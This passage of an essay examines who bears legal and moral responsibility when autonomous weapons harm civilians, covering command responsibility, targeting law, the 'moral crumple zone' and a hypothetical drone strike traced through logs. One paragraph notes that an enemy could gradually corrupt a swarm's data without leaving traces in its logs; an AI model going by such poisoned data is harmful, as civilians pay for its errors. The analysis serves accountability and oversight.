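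*Autonomous and AI-enabled systems* (Wood, 2026) puts more weight on the limits people set before launch. Wood compares a weapon to an office thermostat. If a colleague with a medical condition visits and Wood forgets to raise the temperature, Wood is at fault, even though the thermostat adjusted the heating by itself. Similarly, an officer who knows that a weapon mistakes bulldozers for tanks must keep it away from building sites, or use it there only when nobody is working. Wood calls a weapon that stays within such limits "will-extending", because it carries out its user's will.

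The thermostat comparison works well for the early river crossing, where the commander's staff forgot to plan for success. But Wood assumes that users act in good faith and that the weapon does not learn in the field, and the second assumption excludes the machines that worried Matthias most. A thermostat also has one user, whereas several people handle a weapon's settings, and each may think that somebody else has checked them.

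Devitt asks whether a team that plans a mission should share responsibility for it, since it may be unreasonable to hold one commander responsible for all the future decisions of an autonomous fleet. She also describes a simulation tool that degrades individual sensors and radio links, so planners can see whether a mission still follows the commander's intent when its data are late or wrong. Officers who watched such a failure in simulation could not later claim it was unforeseeable. But an army can divide responsibility among so many people that no one's part seems to justify a penalty, unless it gives each task to a named person.

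An essay from the Hoover Institution extends the search for responsible people to the weapon's whole life, because human control is greatest during design and testing and least in flight. Its model is air-crash investigation, in which investigators use logs to trace a failure to poor training or a faulty part. Civil aviation is a slightly awkward model for assigning blame, because international rules make prevention the sole purpose of a crash investigation, partly so that witnesses will talk freely. An army that wants both honest testimony and discipline probably needs a separate inquiry for each.

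### The legal route to each person

The table lists the main legal ways to hold the people involved with a weapon, and the state they serve, accountable. National laws differ, and the "dereliction" entries follow US military law, which punishes service members who neglect their duties.

| Candidate | Legal route | Mental element | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commander | War crime for her own orders, command responsibility for subordinates' crimes, dereliction | Intent or knowledge; "knew or should have known"; neglect | A failed machine has committed no crime |
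| Operator | War crime if she attacks civilians or knowingly lets an attack on them continue, dereliction | Intent or knowledge; neglect | She may have had seconds to decide and a misleading screen |
| Mission planner | Taking part in or assisting a war crime, dereliction | Intent or knowledge, sometimes a purpose to assist; neglect | Others approved the settings |
| Maintainer | Dereliction, or assisting a war crime in the case of sabotage | Neglect; knowledge or purpose | It is hard to prove that the fault caused the attack |
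| Developer | Assisting a war crime, negligence under national law | Knowledge or purpose; carelessness | The work may predate the war, and the state approved it |
| Contractor | Civil suit or contract penalty for a company, national criminal law for its staff | From none to intent, depending on the claim | Immunities protect military suppliers |
| State | International law of state responsibility | None in general, though some rules require one | Few courts can hear a claim without the state's consent |

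The mental element is the biggest obstacle to a war-crimes conviction. The Rome Statute, which governs the International Criminal Court, normally requires intent and knowledge. A person must mean to cause a result or be aware that it will follow in the ordinary course of events. A commander who knows that one attack in a hundred may hit a civilian vehicle does not usually meet that standard. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted recklessness for unlawful attacks on civilians, so the same attack might be a crime under its case law but not under the Rome Statute.

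Some writers try to fill the responsibility gap with older legal doctrines. IEET's *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap* discusses the legal scholar Neha Jain's survey of these doctrines and notes that law has long dealt with people who direct others to do wrong. A man who tricks a child into delivering a bomb is guilty of the bombing, although the child is not. By analogy, an officer who deliberately sends a drone against civilians would be as guilty as one who shot them. The analogy applies to malicious users but is of little help when the harm comes from a mistake, such as a planner copying an old map.

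The Pentagon's directive places its duty of "appropriate care" on those who "authorize the use of, direct the use of, or operate" the weapons, in a passage quoted in Deptula's *An Operational Perspective on the Ethics of the Use of Autonomous Weapons*. The directive contains little about support staff. The quoted passage does not cover the work of a technician who misaligns a camera, although other military rules do.

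Suing the manufacturer is difficult too, at least in the United States. After the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, passengers' families sued the government and companies that helped build the ship's Aegis combat system. In 1992 a federal appeals court rejected the claims because American law bars suits over combat. A supplier may also have a defence if the government approved precise specifications, the product met them, and the supplier disclosed the dangers it knew about.

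The state is usually the easiest candidate to identify. It is responsible for the conduct of its armed forces, even when they disobey orders, and for contractors whom it directs or controls. If an attack broke an international obligation, such as the duty to do everything feasible to verify a target, nobody has to prove which officer was careless. But a reasonable mistake may break no rule, and victims can seldom find a court that will hear their case. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of those killed on Iran Air Flight 655, which a US warship had shot down in 1988, but it did not accept legal liability. Such payments can help families without identifying who made the error.

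### Command responsibility without human subordinates

Command responsibility makes a commander liable for her subordinates' crimes if she knew or should have known about them and failed to take necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or punish them. Lawmakers wrote it for commanders who look away while their troops murder prisoners, and it applies even if they did not order the killing.

Command responsibility fits machines badly because it requires an underlying crime. A drone has no intent, so when it hits an ambulance by mistake, there may be no criminal act for the commander to answer for. She also cannot court-martial the drone, and deleting its software would not deter other drones. She controls troops through means such as training and discipline. The equivalents for a drone are testing and programming, but people outside her command do most of that work. If an operator uses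 the drone to commit a crime, command responsibility applies as it would if he had used a rifle.

Miller (2021), in *Command Responsibility*, proposes command responsibility as a model for human control. Miller, a US Army lawyer, argues that commanders control an operation as a whole, have never controlled each pull of the trigger, and have a legal duty to use their control to prevent violations. In his view, "meaningful human control" should therefore mean enough control for a commander to meet that duty. He derives three design requirements for autonomous weapons: commanders must be able to understand what the weapon can and cannot do and explain this to their forces, limit at least where and when it operates, and investigate effectively when it does something unexpected.

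The amount of control then depends on the weapon and the place. Miller imagines a tank-hunting weapon that mistakes civilian objects for tanks slightly more often than a person would. A commander might let it operate unsupervised on a road far from any town, with roadblocks to keep civilians out, and use helicopters with human pilots in the towns. To use it closer to civilians, she might have to add no-fire areas or human supervision. If supervision were legally necessary, the weapon would have to stop attacking when jamming cut the link. That requirement would have forced the river brigade to decide openly whether its twenty-minute lost-link setting was lawful.

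Miller also responds to the responsibility gap. A commander who properly uses a tested weapon is not liable if it does something wholly unforeseeable, just as she would not be liable for a guided bomb with a hidden fault. But she must report the failure and have it investigated. If she keeps using the weapon in the same way and the failure happens again, she can no longer say she did not expect it. She also may not rely blindly on assurances from her superiors, because she is legally expected to seek out reasonably available information.

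Miller goes too far when he says that an unintended action can be unforeseeable only the first time, because knowing about one fault does not reveal every other. The two Patriot shootdowns in 2003 came ten days apart, but the first began with a misclassified aircraft and the second with a false detection of a missile. A software update can also introduce a new kind of failure, and a hundred drones with the same hidden fault can all fail before anyone investigates the first failure. Miller accepts that investigators must be able to find out why the software acted as it did. Otherwise, he writes, commanders may have to restrict the weapon severely or stop using it.

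His proposal therefore sets out what designers and commanders must do, and makes neglect easier to prove when they don't do it. A drone's mistake would still not count as a crime by a subordinate, so prosecutors would need a law that punishes the commander's own failure.

### When support staff become lawful targets

Support staff can also become targets. Uniformed drone mechanics generally belong to the armed forces, so the enemy may lawfully attack them even while they sleep. The 1977 First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions protects civilians from attack "unless and for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities".

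The treaty does not define direct participation. In 2009, Red Cross guidance set three conditions: the act must be likely to harm the enemy's military operations, kill or injure protected people, or destroy protected objects; it must cause that harm in one step or be an integral part of a coordinated operation that directly causes it; and it must be meant to help one side against the other. Under the guidance, loading bombs onto an aircraft for a particular attack counts as direct participation, but moving bombs into storage for unspecified later use does not.

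By this reasoning, a civilian who repairs drone cameras in a depot keeps her protection from attack, because nobody yet knows where the drones will fly. If she attaches warheads at the launch site for a specific mission, she probably loses that protection while she does the work and while she travels to and from it. An engineer who retrains recognition software for general use resembles a worker in a munitions factory. A colleague who loads the target profile for a particular attack, or changes the drones' settings in flight, is much closer to taking part in hostilities, even from an office in another country.

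An urgent correction is harder to classify. Suppose engineers work overnight because the drones keep missing disguised lorries and the brigade intends to attack at dawn. The correction serves a known operation, but it may also go to every other brigade. The American government does not accept all of the Red Cross guidance and weighs several factors, including how close the work is to combat. Even if the engineers keep their protection from attack, the building they work in may be a military target. An attacker would then have to count their likely deaths when judging whether the civilian harm would be excessive.

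Civilians who take part directly in hostilities also lack a soldier's immunity from prosecution for lawful acts of war. If the enemy captures them, it may try them under its own law for killing its soldiers. An army that hires contractors instead of soldiers to load target files may therefore expose the contractors to attack and prosecution without telling them. It could avoid this by giving mission-specific work to soldiers and general development to civilians, although the same person may have to do both.

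### The moral crumple zone

Blame can also fall on people who had little control. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that when a complex automated system fails, the nearest human operator may be held responsible. In her account, the operator absorbs the blame and so protects the technology and its makers, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

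One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Operators misread the situation partly because a control-panel light showed that a valve had received the command to close, when it was stuck open. Public accounts emphasised operator error, although the designers had chosen what the light would show.

A later road accident shows that the idea can be hard to apply. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The software had detected her more than five seconds before the impact but failed to identify her as a pedestrian, and Uber had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking during automated driving. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company. The safety driver, who had been looking away from the road, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received probation. She was at fault, so she was not simply a scapegoat,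 but the criminal case left out most of the people who had designed a test that relied on a bored human to pay attention.

Surveys can test part of Elish's idea by asking who people blame. If the operator is a crumple zone, people should blame her more than her control warrants, and the machine or its makers less. *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (2018) reports three studies of crashes in which a person and a machine shared the driving. When only one made an error, participants blamed whichever had erred. When both erred, participants blamed the machine less, as Elish would expect.

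Experiments closer to warfare are less favourable to her view. In *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, Kneer and Christen presented people in the United States, Japan and Germany with Sparrow's example of the weapon that bombs surrendering soldiers. Participants were quite willing to hold the autonomous system morally responsible, and they partly excused the humans who worked with it.

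Dawtry and Callan's *Hazardous machinery* reports three experiments in which people attributed more agency to a machine when they regarded it as an autonomous robot. In the last experiment, about a military robot that killed a civilian, participants blamed a more sophisticated robot more than a simpler one, but blamed the responsible humans about equally in both cases. Meier, Wylie and Laham's *Who's to Blame?* reports three studies with 628 participants, which included stories about military decisions. In the first two, participants blamed rule-breakers more than rule-followers, by a similar margin for humans and machines.

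Firefighters and other emergency staff may think more like soldiers, since they belong to disciplined services and work with dangerous equipment. *Acceptance and Responsibility Attribution Toward Autonomous Ambulances Across Driving Conditions* (2026) surveyed 34 fire service staff about who would be mainly responsible for an autonomous ambulance. Eighteen named the crew on board under both driving conditions they considered. Some of the others named the crew's organisation or the system and its manufacturer. However, the sample was small, the survey was not about weapons, and a crew that can take the wheel may deserve that responsibility.

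The surveys show that the public does not automatically blame the operator. They are weaker evidence of how armies and courts assign blame, because participants read a short, clear story, while an inquiry must deal with disputed facts and institutions that want to protect themselves. Official discipline has not always fallen on the operator either; after Uruzgan, senior officers were reprimanded. A better test would give soldiers the same case file but vary how long the operator had to stop the attack. If they blamed the operator as much for missing a two-second chance as for ignoring a two-minute one, that would strongly support Elish's idea.

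### Twelve drones and an old target file

Suppose a brigade uses twelve autonomous drones to stop enemy armour in a valley. The company that supplies their target files discovers that version 7 makes the drones mistake a tracked crane, which electricity crews use, for an armoured recovery vehicle. On Monday it releases a corrected version 8 but labels the update "routine". On Thursday a uniformed data specialist loads version 7 because she has not connected her laptop to the network all week.

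With enemy tanks already moving, the operations officer signs off on the mission after two minutes of checking instead of his usual twenty, and does not reach the page with the version number. One operator supervises all twelve drones. Four of them raise alerts at once. Each will attack in twelve seconds unless she stops it, and she needs ten seconds to check one. She checks the drone nearest a village and lets it attack a real tank. One of the others kills three electricians in a crane.

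Nobody meant to attack civilians, so a war-crimes charge would probably fail against any of them. The operator had time to examine only one alert in four. Whoever gave her twelve drones and a twelve-second limit could have worked out beforehand that she would miss some alerts, even though her average workload may have looked reasonable. If each drone raised an alert every ten minutes on average, she would receive 72 an hour and spend only twelve minutes checking them. But if the alerts came at random, about a dozen an hour would arrive while she was busy with another, and most of those would expire before she could check them. She would still be a convenient crumple zone, because the recording would show an alert that she never opened.

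The data specialist had a duty to load the current file, so neglect is a plausible charge if somebody told her that version 8 existed. The company knew about the danger to civilians and still labelled the correction as routine, which may matter more than her loading the old file. The officer's haste may be less serious than it looks, because unless the form showed the latest version beside the loaded one, reading every page would have shown him only that the drones had version 7.

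The commander's accountability depends on what she knew. If an earlier mission had flown with an old file, or if her staff had complained about rushed approvals, Miller would expect her to have acted. The state has the weakest excuse. A correction had existed for three days and would have taken minutes to load, so the state would find it hard to argue that using it was not feasible.

The current file would have prevented these deaths. An approval form that flagged the old version, or an operator with only three drones, would very probably have prevented them too. Each failure was therefore necessary for the result. The shares of responsibility do not have to add up to 100%, and the company's carelessness does not make the officer less responsible.

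An investigator would need records from all of them:

| Record | What it could establish | What it would leave out |
|---|---|---|
| File version on each drone at launch, with a digital fingerprint | Which drones carried version 7 | Why the specialist loaded it |
| Release notice for version 8, with recipients and times | Whether the company warned the brigade | Whether readers understood the danger |
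| Mission settings, with the author and time of each change | Who chose the twelve-second limit | What the commander said aloud |
| Approval record, including the pages opened | What the officer saw before signing | Pressure from his superiors |
| Drone images, match scores, alerts and times | What the software detected and when it attacked | Whether its sensors showed the truth |
| Recording of the operator's screen, inputs and radio links | Whether she could have stopped the attack | What she noticed and believed |
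| Duty rosters, workload tests and training records | Who assigned twelve drones to one person, and on what evidence | Informal habits in the unit |
| Maintenance and earlier incident reports | Whether a camera was faulty, or the commander had warning | Near misses that nobody reported |

Like Omand, DKI APCSS's *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026) argues that such records could make accountability sharper than it is for human decisions. It adds that an audit trail gives others evidence for judging a commander but does not absolve her. Investigators would still need interviews to learn what the logs leave out. *Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022) proposes asking people at which decision points they felt responsible, and how they worked out which person or system was responsible at each. If the specialist, the officer and the operator each said that someone else had checked the file, the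 investigator would have found a fault missing from the logs.

Burak Oktenli, in the Lieber Institute's *Whose Decision Was It?* (2026), describes what a good log of a drone swarm would contain: whether the sensors agreed, the probability the system assigned to its conclusion, what drove that conclusion, and whether it wavered. He also warns that a log can be perfectly consistent and still be false. An enemy who gradually corrupts a swarm's data over several weeks may leave nothing unusual in its records. Investigators therefore need to know where the data came from and who checked it, as well as how the drones used it.

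They also need to know how the drones combined their decisions. Oktenli distinguishes swarms that attack only if every member's own threshold is met, swarms that succeed if enough members reach their targets, and swarms that follow a leader. If only one of the twelve drones had carried the old file, version 7, and all twelve had to agree, the other eleven would probably have prevented the attack on the crane. If that drone had been the leader, all twelve might have treated the crane as a target. Engineers and commanders choose the rule before the swarm flies, so Oktenli wants the legal review of a new weapon to identify where a human makes a judgment under each rule.

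He considers responsibility easiest to trace when every member must confirm, because he assumes that the confirmations are human and on record, which is true of a team of pilots. When twelve drones confirm a target by themselves, the log contains twelve software outputs, and the last human judgments were made by the people who chose the file, the threshold and the number of drones per operator. The log may also be lost if jamming keeps a drone from sending a copy before it explodes on its target.
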